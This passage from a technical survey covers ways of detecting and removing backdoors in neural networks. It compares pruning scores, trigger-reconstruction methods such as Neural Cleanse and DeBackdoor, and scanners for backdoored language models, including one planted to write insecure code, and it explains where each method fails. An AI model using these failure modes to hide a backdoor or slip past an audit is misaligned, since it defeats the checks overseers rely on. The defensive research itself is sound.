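0.2 × L_clean(m) + 0.8 × L_disturbed(m)

where m is the list of mask values and L_clean is the loss on clean images. L_disturbed is the loss on the same images after the most harmful change the method can find, with a limit of 40% on each neuron's weights and bias. A neuron's mask falls if the neuron does harm when disturbed and contributes little otherwise. After 2,000 training steps, the auditor deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

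Wu and Wang tested ANP on a ResNet-18 with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. It cut the success rates of six backdoors from 93–100% to 0.3–4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. With the same images, pruning the least active neurons and then fine-tuning left the Blend backdoor with a 65% success rate.

A clean network has some sensitive neurons too. When Wu and Wang searched for the most harmful change in ten steps instead of one, ANP deleted 296 neurons instead of 233, but the Blend backdoor's success rate rose from 0.5% to 31%. They argue that such a strong disturbance makes too many neurons look suspicious for ANP to pick out the backdoor neurons.

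The choice of layer also matters. In a small network trained on MNIST, deleting two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later layer reduced attack success only to 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92%. An auditor who ranks neurons in only one layer may therefore delete many neurons and get a worse result.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, use the same kind of disturbance to decide whether a model has a backdoor. They find the weight changes that most harm the model's performance on clean images. They then train a mask over the features that reach the last layer, separating those needed for correct answers from the rest, and run clean images through the disturbed model using only the features that aren't needed. If the answers are concentrated in one class, they judge that the model has a backdoor.

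Using 1% of the training data, BAN correctly classified 350 of 360 CIFAR-10 models and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. To repair a model, Xu and colleagues fine-tune its weights on 5% of the data, without deleting any, so that it gives correct answers both with and without the disturbance. This cut the average success rate of five backdoors from 99.3% to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning only cut the success rate to 38.8%.

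BAN assumes that the last layer's features can be divided into clean and backdoor ones, but its own measurements show that this isn't always so. For three newer attacks, the features outside the mask strongly misled the classifier, with a loss of at least 2.25, but for BadNets and Blend the loss was only 0.26 and 0.20. The division can also depend heavily on the penalty on the size of the mask. Xu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.75. In one example, the mask kept 7,898 of 8,192 features at 0.7 but only 597 at 0.8.

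### Neurons that can change the answer

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, measured what a neuron can do to the output instead of how it behaves on clean data. The auditor needs one clean image for each label. For each image, the auditor keeps the other neurons in the layer at their normal values, varies the activation of one neuron, and records how far each label's output rises. A backdoor neuron should raise the same label on every image, so the method takes the smallest rise across the images. The neuron's score is then

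score = rise of the most affected label − rise of the second most affected label

Suppose one neuron raises "airplane" by at least 5 on every image and no other label by more than 1, so its score is 4. A second neuron raises "airplane" by 6 and "ship" by 5, so its score is only 1. It probably responds to a feature that both classes share.

A neuron that responds to a distinctive ordinary feature can also get a high score, so ABS searches for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron and checks whether applying the pattern to clean images makes the model give them the same label. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, and it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings.

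ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the score of the attacker's label, though it doesn't require that neuron to be inactive on clean data. Testing groups of neurons quickly takes much more compute, because a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 possible pairs and about 22 million groups of three. The method also assumes that each target label has one trigger and that this trigger works on inputs of every class.

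### Scores that use triggered inputs

An attacker who uses a backdoor has to submit triggered inputs, so an auditor may be able to collect some. Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, start with 100 unlabelled test images, ten of which contain the trigger. To find these ten, they use each image in turn to choose which neurons to prune, combining the neurons' activity on that image with a second score computed from the whole batch. They then count how many of the model's predictions change. Pruning guided by a triggered image should disable the backdoor and so change the predictions for the other triggered images. They use the six images that cause the most changes as the triggered sample.

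They then estimate each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team's result:

φᵢ = average over random orders of [V(with neuron i) − V(without neuron i)]

V is the model's performance at the point in each order where neuron i is deleted. This accounts for neurons that can replace each other. With two copies of D in the toy network, only deleting the second one stops the knife with the sticker. Each copy comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

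Guan and colleagues calculate two such rankings. One uses attack success on the suspected images, and the other uses accuracy on the whole batch, with the model's original predictions as labels. They delete the neurons that rank near the top for attack success and near the bottom for accuracy. The table gives average results over seven backdoors, or six for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

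| Network and dataset | Measure | Before | Fine-Pruning | ANP | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 88.2% | 66.1% | 12.7% | 2.3% |
| | Clean accuracy | 92.3% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 85.4% | 83.1% | Not usable | 2.6% |
| | Clean accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% | Not usable | 87.6% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Attack success | 99.0% | 87.0% | 46.1% | 2.1% |
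| | Clean accuracy | 54.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

The comparison is unequal because the Shapley method had some triggered images, while Fine-Pruning and ANP had only clean images, 5% of the training data. The triggered images mattered more than the Shapley formula. Average attack success on the first network was 16% when Guan and colleagues ranked neurons by activation on the detected images instead of by Shapley value, and 65% when they kept the Shapley values but picked the images at random.

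Triggered images may also be too rare to find. When only 1% of test images had triggers, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and reduced attack success to 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%. If the marketplace seller uses the sticker in one of every 10,000 photographs, a pool of 2,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one with the sticker. There are no triggered inputs to collect if the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet.

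### Why the published results vary so much

ANP's results against Blend on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the test. After pruning, Blend's success rate was 0.5% in Wu and Wang's experiment, 37% in Guan and colleagues' and 97% in Xu and colleagues'. The networks, training data and versions of the attack weren't identical, but all three teams used a form of ResNet-18.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran 11,492 combinations of attacks, defences and settings. ANP did well on three datasets with small images but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. The results of pruning methods also depended strongly on the cutoff for removing neurons. A cutoff chosen on one model can therefore be wrong for the next, and an auditor without the trigger can't correct it by measuring how often the attack succeeds. ANP and some related methods also need batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations,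 so ANP couldn't run on the VGG19 model in the table.

A low poisoning rate can make backdoor neurons harder to separate from clean ones. Against one attack, ANP deleted 466 neurons when 10% of the training data was poisoned but 328 when 5% was. For BadNets, the loss on the features outside BAN's mask was 2.06 at a 10% poisoning rate and 0.17 at 1%. Min, Qin and colleagues likewise found that features of triggered and clean images mix at low rates. BAN's fine-tuning still reduced attack success to 2.7% at the 1% rate, so a repair can work even when the ranking is unclear.

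### What the scores pick up in the toy network

The toy network, with its dedicated neuron D and shared neuron C, makes the assumptions easier to test.

Fine-Pruning ranks D first because its average activation on clean photographs is zero. ANP misses D because D receives s = 0 on these photographs and has no bias, so its output stays zero when its weight changes by 40%.

ANP works only if D is nearly silent on clean inputs but still able to respond to some of them. Suppose D = ReLU(2s − 0.5), and a yellow price tag looks enough like the sticker to give s = 0.2. D normally outputs 0 on a photograph of a knife with this tag, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. If the weight rises by 40% and the bias moves 40% closer to zero, D becomes 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26. The loss on that photograph rises from 0.40 to 0.50, which pushes ANP toward lowering D's mask.

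| Method | Dedicated neuron D | Shared neuron C |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | First on the list | Low on the list, because C is active on clean photographs |
| ANP | Found only if some clean photographs nearly activate it | Same score as in the clean network |
| ABS | High score, which the search for an input can confirm | Same score as in the clean network, so only the search can reveal the sticker |
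| Shapley ranking | Deleted, because it matters only to the attack | Kept, because accuracy also depends on it |
| BAN | Found only if some clean photographs nearly activate it | Same verdict as for the clean network |

The shared version is hard to detect with any score based on clean photographs, because its activations and outputs on those photographs match the clean network's. Disturbing the weights by a percentage or stimulating a neuron directly also has the same effect on both networks when they process these photographs. The scores are therefore the same, so changing the cut-off can't help.

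Real networks aren't this tidy. A poisoned update usually leaves traces on clean inputs, and an auditor may be able to detect them.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compare such scores with a direct measure, the average change in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added. Calculating this change requires the trigger. In the toy network, it is 2 for D in the dedicated version and 2 for C in the shared one. The paper reports that existing scores often agree poorly with this measure, so pruning based on them often deletes the wrong neurons.

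Their own method looks for one shift in the features before the last layer instead of ranking neurons separately. For each class k, it finds the smallest shift s that moves every clean example into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every example i

The w's are the last layer's weights for each class, and xᵢ is the feature vector of example i. A class that needs an unusually small shift is suspect, because poisoning tends to move that class's boundary closer to the clean data. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers even when this shift is present. In a ResNet-18, the shift correlated strongly with the changes that the real trigger caused. But in the shared toy network, the shift would be the same as in the clean network, because both networks have the same last layer and the same features for all clean examples.

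Nguyen and colleagues also avoid deleting neurons from their malware classifiers. They use clean data to select suspicious neurons, then reverse the direction of those neurons' weight updates during fine-tuning. With 1% of the training data, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to almost zero. A wrongly selected neuron stays in the network, but the reversed updates can still damage it.

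### Ranking in language models

The same idea applies to language models, which have many more neurons. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) weakens the outputs of the selected neurons, which on average make up only 0.1% of the total. The researchers chose the method's settings to keep this share within a reasonable range, so it doesn't measure the size of the backdoors.

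An auditor can also rank the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Antoun and colleagues found that features that detect the Gaperon models' triggers equally well can differ greatly in their effect on the output. Ranking features by detection can therefore give different top features than ranking them by effect. Both rankings in that study required the trigger.

Methods that test one component at a time are also poorly suited to backdoors spread across many components. The French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced relied on many attention heads in the early layers, so even the highest-scoring head would explain little of the backdoor's effect.

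### Old skills that look like a backdoor

Suppose the marketplace classifier has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, as a ResNet-18 does. In June, an auditor ranks them using that month's photographs and finds 60 quiet channels. Twelve serve the backdoor. Another 40 serve older tasks that the June sample doesn't include, such as recognising fireworks, which sellers sell mainly in December. The other eight are dead, meaning no input activates them.

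Deleting all 60 channels removes the backdoor but also the model's old skills. Deleting only some of them is no safer, because all 60 have an average activation of zero and their order on the list is arbitrary. If the auditor deletes a random 30, about six will be backdoor channels and 20 will serve old tasks.

The June photographs won't reveal this damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues use a common measure called the defence effectiveness rating, which rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a fall in clean accuracy:

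DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

If pruning reduces attack success from 95% to 5% and June accuracy doesn't change, the rating is (0.90 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. If accuracy across all the tasks has fallen from 95% to 80%, the rating for all the tasks would be 0.875, but the auditor doesn't have the data to calculate it.

Even without missing tasks, small differences in this rating may mean little. *TARE* (2026) compares what a backdoored model loses under a defence with what a twin that was never poisoned loses. Fine-pruning's rank among the defences changed with the scoring convention. In the main comparison, the five methods' ratings for backdoor removal were within 0.003 of each other.

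Now suppose the backdoor uses 12 of the most active channels instead. The quiet list then contains only the 40 old-task channels and the eight dead ones, so deleting all 48 destroys the old skills and leaves the backdoor intact. An auditor who continues down the ranking will delete the backdoor channels last, after the classifier has stopped working.

Fine-Pruning tested networks that had each learned one task, using clean data that covered it, so this problem didn't arise. In a continual learner, quiet neurons hold skills the model isn't currently using. An audit based on a short sample will mistake more of these neurons for part of a backdoor as the model's training history grows.

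### Why a ranking goes stale

An update can change a neuron's rank without changing its role in the backdoor. Suppose that by November, sellers are listing fireworks again and have started using yellow price tags. The 40 old-task channels become active, the price tags slightly activate the 12 backdoor channels, and 30 channels for garden tools go silent. A new list of silent channels contains these 30 and the eight dead ones, but no backdoor channels, although the sticker still triggers the backdoor.

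Using the June list in November is no better, because deleting the channels on it would still remove the backdoor, but the classifier could no longer recognise fireworks just as sellers begin to list them.

Training also changes the scores directly, since it may change the weights that lead into a neuron and the neurons in earlier layers that supply its inputs. Guo and colleagues found that important neurons tend to change least between tasks, so rankings may go out of date fastest for the less important neurons, which Fine-Pruning targets. A fixed cutoff adds to the problem, because an ANP mask that moves from 0.19 to 0.21 takes its neuron off the deletion list even though the neuron has hardly changed.

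The auditor therefore needs to recalculate the ranking for each checkpoint, which is quick for small models. ANP took about four minutes on a CIFAR-10 network and BAN's detection took less than one, although BAN needed 19 minutes for a model with 200 ImageNet classes. Obtaining suitable clean data for every release is likely to be harder.

Pruning at every update gradually shrinks the network. If the auditor deletes the least active 5% of the remaining channels each week, 512 channels fall to about 250 after 14 weeks (512 × 0.95¹⁴). The dead channels go early, so later rounds remove more of the channels that the model needs at other times of year. A stopping rule that allows a 4% loss of accuracy has the same weakness, because each round can lose another 4% unless the auditor measures the loss from the original model.

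Networks trained on harder tasks have fewer redundant neurons, which Guan and colleagues give as part of the reason for the larger accuracy loss on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Heavy pruning also leaves a model with fewer spare neurons for learning new tasks. The next backdoor may then have to share neurons with normal behaviour, and ranking neurons from least to most active won't reveal it there.

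### Better data and more than one score

Clean data from every past task solve much of the June problem. If the sample includes fireworks and the other old tasks, all 40 channels for those tasks become active. The quiet list then shrinks to 20, the 12 backdoor channels and the eight dead ones, and the auditor can delete them all without losing a useful channel. If the sample activates only 36 of the 40, the list has 24 channels, and deleting them removes four useful ones.

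The old data also need enough weight in the average. Suppose a fireworks channel has an activation of 0.5 on fireworks and zero on everything else. If fireworks make up 2% of the sample, the channel's average is 0.01. A backdoor channel with an activation of 2 on the sticker averages 0.02 if 1% of the stored photographs are poisoned, so the auditor would delete the fireworks channel first. If the auditor instead averages each task separately and keeps each channel's highest average, the fireworks channel scores 0.5.

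Old photographs can therefore create a new problem if they come from a poisoned replay store. The auditor needs a trusted sample that covers the old tasks, and a company may not have kept one.

A second score can narrow the list further. Suppose ANP flags 30 channels, and 11 of them are also among the 24 quiet ones. If 10 of these 11 serve the backdoor, deleting only the 11 removes one useful channel instead of four. But it leaves two backdoor channels in place, which may be enough for the trigger to keep working on some photographs.

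If the backdoor uses busy channels, the quiet list misses them, and so does the overlap. The auditor should therefore use the overlap to decide what to delete, but also examine channels that only one score flags. The most useful check on those channels is a different kind of evidence, such as a Shapley ranking with triggered inputs or ABS's search for an input that activates the channel. Fine-Pruning, ANP and BAN all rely on how the model behaves on clean data, so if all three find nothing, the auditor can't treat those results as independent.

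## Inspecting a model by sampling neurons, inputs and candidate triggers

One pass through a network computes every neuron's activation, so an auditor who needs only activations has no reason to leave any neurons out. Other tests, such as stimulating a neuron as ABS does or having a person study what activates it, take time for each neuron, so the auditor may examine a random sample.

If b of a layer's N neurons carry the backdoor and the auditor draws n of them, the probability of drawing at least one backdoor neuron is

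P = 1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. If 20 of 4,096 neurons carry the backdoor, a sample of 100 contains at least one with a probability of about 39%, and a sample of 500 with about 93%. But the sample of 500 contains only 2.4 of the 20 on average, so deleting the ones it contains may not stop the backdoor. For an even chance of drawing all 20, the auditor would need about 3,957 neurons, or 97% of the layer.

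In practice, the auditor doesn't know b. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) set to zero all but the 1% of neurons in an image classifier's second-to-last layer that reacted most to the trigger, and the attack still worked. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, 1% is about 41, and a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 64% of the time. If a single neuron carried the backdoor, the sample would include it 2.4% of the time.

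### Drawing a neuron is not recognising it

These probabilities cover only whether backdoor neurons are in the sample, and the auditor still has to recognise them. Suppose 400 of the 4,096 neurons are silent on the auditor's clean inputs, including ten of the 20 that carry the backdoor. A sample of 500 then contains about 49 silent neurons, of which only one or two serve the backdoor. The rest may serve old tasks or nothing. The other ten backdoor neurons are shared with normal tasks, so they look ordinary on clean inputs.

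The 93% is therefore an upper limit. If the auditor's test detects only one in ten of the backdoor neurons it examines, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 22%.

Repeated sampling only raises the chance of drawing a neuron that carries the backdoor. If the same 20 neurons carry it throughout, and the auditor takes a new sample of 100 neurons after each of five updates, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises from 39% to 92%. Without triggered inputs, a shared neuron will look as normal in the fifth sample as in the first.

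A backdoor is easier to recognize when the inputs contain its trigger, but the neurons that react to these inputs may have different roles. In the Gaperon language models, Antoun and colleagues found separate features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and tracking the output language.

### Waiting for the trigger to appear

The auditor could look for triggered inputs among the ones users submit. If 1 in 100,000 carries the trigger, the probability that 10,000 random inputs contain at least one is

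1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10%

Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300,000 inputs. The marketplace receives 10,000 photographs a week, so collecting that many would take 30 weeks, and its classifier would change 30 times in the meantime. Cursor Tab receives more than 400 million requests a day, so it would need about a minute.

Recognizing the trigger is again the harder part. If the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs, those 300,000 contain about 15,000 mistakes, and the sticker causes about three of them. A reviewer would have to check every mistake and notice that three of the banned items have the same sticker beside them.

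Random artificial inputs are even less likely to contain the trigger. In one test by Wang, Yao and colleagues, the trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Even if every pixel of a random image were either black or white, with equal probability, the whole square would be white in only about one image in 65,536.

*PoisHygiene* (Guo, Wang and Liu, 2020) also starts from random noise, but uses the model's loss to guide the noise towards a label's possible poisoned region. In that region, the model assigns the label with low loss to inputs that should have a different one. The method also needs other models trained for the same task, but they can be poor. For handwritten digits, 60% accuracy was enough.

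### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger itself. An auditor normally has to change a large part of each image to make a clean classifier give every image the same label. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small patch is enough.

The auditor picks a label t and searches for a mask m and a pattern p that

minimise L(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p)) + λ |m|

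over a set of clean images x. Here f is the model, p holds the new pixel values, and m sets how far they replace the old ones, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The first term is small when the altered images receive label t. The second is the total size of the mask, and its weight λ changes during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

The auditor repeats this for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers:

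anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the sizes and their median. If the sizes are normally distributed, the factor 1.4826 makes the index roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Suppose nine labels need triggers of 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81 and 85 pixels, and the attacker's label needs only 16. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the attacker's label has an index of 55 / 10.4 = 5.3. Now suppose clean updates weaken the backdoor, and the smallest pattern that converts 99% of the images to the attacker's label grows to 52 pixels. The index falls to 1.8 and the method misses the backdoor, although the original patch may still work on many images.

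The method can't flag anything in the marketplace classifier, which has only two labels. The two sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers, all with attack success rates above 97%. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the attacker's label but also 23 others. That scan took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that ends most searches early. For a model released every five hours, as Composer sometimes is, the full scan would finish after the next checkpoint was out.

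The reconstructed trigger can work even if it looks different from the real one. In another face-recognition model, the attacker's patch covered 576 pixels and the reconstruction only about 171. The two triggers also activate largely the same neurons. In a traffic-sign classifier, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the real one. An auditor can therefore use a successful reconstruction to create the triggered inputs needed to recognise backdoor neurons.

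### When updates weaken the backdoor

The 99% requirement is a problem for models that keep training, because clean updates lower the attack success rate. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with Neural Cleanse and TABOR, another detector that looks for an unusually small trigger. The table gives the average anomaly index over five models, before and after one clean update. Li and colleagues did not report scores for clean models after the update.

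| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after | TABOR, before | TABOR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | – | 1.84 | – |
| BadNets | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

After one update, Neural Cleanse detected none of the three attacks and TABOR detected only Blend. The backdoors faded gradually over many updates, so a low anomaly index after the first update is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

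One remedy is to accept triggers that work on fewer images. Li and colleagues tried this on the initial models, before any update had weakened the backdoors.

| Detector | Required success | Clean | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75% | 1.26 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| Neural Cleanse | 50% | 2.27 | 3.23 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| Neural Cleanse | 25% | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
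| TABOR | 75% | 1.90 | 2.89 | 2.46 | 1.86 |
| TABOR | 50% | 1.34 | 2.06 | 3.02 | 1.52 |
| TABOR | 25% | 3.31 | 2.41 | 2.01 | 1.51 |

Clean models scored an average of 2.27 with Neural Cleanse at a 50% requirement and 3.31 with TABOR at 25%, so both detectors would wrongly flag them as backdoored. With TABOR at 25%, clean models even scored higher than backdoored ones. Both detectors also missed WaNet at every lowered requirement.

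The clean scores don't rise steadily as the requirement falls, so part of the pattern may be noise. Each average covers only five models, and each index depends on the spread of ten trigger sizes. At 75%, both detectors still caught BadNets and Blend without flagging the average clean model, so a modest reduction might work. But Li and colleagues report no results for lower requirements on updated models, even though those models are the ones that need a lower requirement.

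Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the required success rate made little difference to detection, but Li and colleagues' results show that this doesn't hold for every model.

Natural backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers although nobody planted them, also mislead the search. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point out that Neural Cleanse can find one of these patterns and miss the real trigger. They therefore compare the suspect model with a repaired copy. A natural pattern should work on both, while a planted trigger should work much better on the suspect model.

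They also found that a method that detects backdoors well may not recover their triggers well. In larger models, Neural Cleanse and their own method detected backdoors but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. In smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, it reconstructed the trigger accurately.

### Searching with only the model's outputs

Neural Cleanse needs access to the model's gradients. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's output probabilities and a few clean images. The auditor chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a warp. The method then searches for a trigger of that type by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes one small random change at a time. It keeps every improvement and, mainly in the early stages, some changes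 for the worse, which help it move past triggers that no single small change would improve.

The attack success rate is too coarse to guide the search, since most small changes don't alter any image's predicted label. DeBackdoor uses a smoother score:

score = average over images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

For each image, δ is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. Suppose λ is 10 and there are two labels. If a change raises the target's probability from 40% to 45%, the image's contribution rises from 0.12 to 0.27, even though the model still predicts the other label.

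In the experiments, 32 clean images and 10,000 steps were enough for DeBackdoor's search, which took about a minute or less per label. DeBackdoor applies a cutoff, usually 95%, to the score of each label's best trigger separately, so it can work on a classifier with two labels.

It also found backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed. The table gives the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that each method detected, with false alarm rates of at most 5%. Most of the figures for rival methods come from an earlier paper.

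| Trigger | Images it affects | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All classes | 90% | 100% |
| Faint pattern | All classes | 70% | 90% |
| Colour filter | All classes | 13% | 100% |
| Patch | One class | 7% | 88% |

An attacker on the marketplace may only need the sticker to work on images of knives. A search for triggers that work on every kind of image will miss such a backdoor.

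DeBackdoor can also find strong triggers in clean models. Some of the test triggers for handwritten digits covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, which is large enough to redraw the digit. Whenever DeBackdoor identified the wrong target label for these models, the label was 8, probably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

The choice of cutoff is a problem here too. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise, DeBackdoor scored every backdoored model higher than every clean one. But the backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged only 75%, compared with 16% for the clean ones, so the usual 95% cutoff would miss many backdoors.

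For warping triggers, clean traffic-sign models averaged 47%, so they would be hard to distinguish from a model whose backdoor has faded to 50%. Popovic and colleagues tested only finished models, so they don't show how well DeBackdoor detects fading backdoors.

Scanning every checkpoint also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the scans are independent, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate has a 51% chance of flagging a clean model at least once in 14 weekly scans. The true figure is probably lower because consecutive checkpoints are similar, but that similarity also means a false alarm may recur week after week and be mistaken for confirmation.

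### Learning from examples of backdoored models

MNTD trains a set of clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. According to Popovic and colleagues, it relies on its training models resembling those that real attackers produce. DeBackdoor outperformed it on the 2,000 models of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The best of the 39 competition entries similarly trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 example models.

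This similarity is hard to maintain when a model keeps learning. If the marketplace trains its example models in June, ordinary updates may have moved the classifier's weights far from those of any example by November. Updating 1,000 example models alongside the real one would keep them comparable, but would take 1,000 times the computation of each weekly update. The challenge used only finished models, so it didn't test models that keep learning.

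### Searching for a revealing change to the weights

A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure, which is hard to reconstruct because the words differ each time. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Zhejiang University, instead looks for a small change to the weights. Like ANP, it relies on such a change to activate dormant backdoor neurons without the trigger.

The method takes a pair of classes, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and a few texts from the first class. It multiplies the weights in one attention layer by factors close to 1, chosen so that the model assigns these texts to the second class. It then tests the altered model on other texts from the first class.

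The change should work mainly on the few texts used to find it if the model is clean, but should affect other texts too, and by similar amounts, if the model is backdoored. The method measures how similar these effects are by computing the entropy of the score differences, which is low when the differences are close together. It flags the model if the entropy is below a fixed threshold. It repeats the test for every ordered pair of classes, so a model with four classes needs 12 tests.

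The method's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95 on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean language classifiers. Like ANP, it misses neurons whose input is zero on clean data, such as D in the toy network.

CLIBE still detected 80% of backdoored models when the researchers used less poison, which lowered the attack success rate to 82%. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors that have started to fade, but these backdoors were still strong, and the researchers had not weakened them by training further on clean data.

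### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Trigger reconstruction is much harder in language models because there are so many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 3.4 quadrillion three-token triggers. A scanner that tested 1,000 per second would need more than 100,000 years to try them all.

Ordinary words also produce false leads. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, trained a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative examples so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the model call any review positive. They then scored each token z by

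M(z) = average of [probability of the true class − probability of the target class]

over reviews from the other class, with z added to each. A lower value means a stronger push towards the target. Out of about 30,000 tokens, "seriously" ranked only 830th for the positive class, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient", which suggest a good review even to a clean model.

To remove these false leads, the researchers add a penalty:

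J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z)

C(z) measures how closely the token's effect inside the model resembles the normal difference between negative and positive reviews. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second place. The full method builds a trigger one token at a time and works only for models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers.

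For models that write free text, memorised training data can narrow the search for a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat their poisoned examples, trigger included. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 settings. It then collects fragments that recur in the output and tests them as possible triggers.

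The scanner looks for three effects of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is weak, the model's next words become more predictable, and its output differs from its usual reply. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that the attacker had trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample this small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

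The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful replies.

The scanner works without the attacker's output being known in advance, but its last step depends on the type of behaviour. The researchers checked for insecure code with a program that looks for security flaws, and a backdoor that did something else would need a different check. The models they scanned were also their own and had no further training on clean data. A later update might make a model forget the poisoned examples while the backdoor still works, and the scanner would then have nothing to collect.

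Some models barely memorise their poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method trains a second, public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

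One of their backdoors reacts to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the models was 40 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was only about 3 above, but even this can point an auditor towards the right subject.

The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for eight planted backdoors. The ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. A language model given no information about the backdoors generated the prompts, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but this is less certain for an obscure trigger.

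If the auditor takes the 10,000 ordinary prompts from live traffic and 1 in 100,000 carries the trigger, there is again a 10% chance that at least one does. Here the auditor wants to avoid triggered inputs, because the copy could learn the backdoor from them. It would probably learn little from a single one, but an attacker who uses the trigger often could make the two models respond to it the same way.

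An auditor may instead know which harmful action to look for, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

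## Checking incoming data and each update, and repairing the model

An auditor who receives a finished model has to guess what the trigger looks like. A team that checks every update has an easier job because it receives the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger. At the marketplace, the sticker is in 1 of every 100 photographs in the poisoned batch, but perhaps in only 1 of every 100,000 later photographs. The team also has the checkpoint from before the update, so it can measure what changed. If the backdoor came with a downloaded checkpoint, the team has no poisoned examples to find, so it still has to inspect the model it starts from.

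### Looking for a separate group in the data

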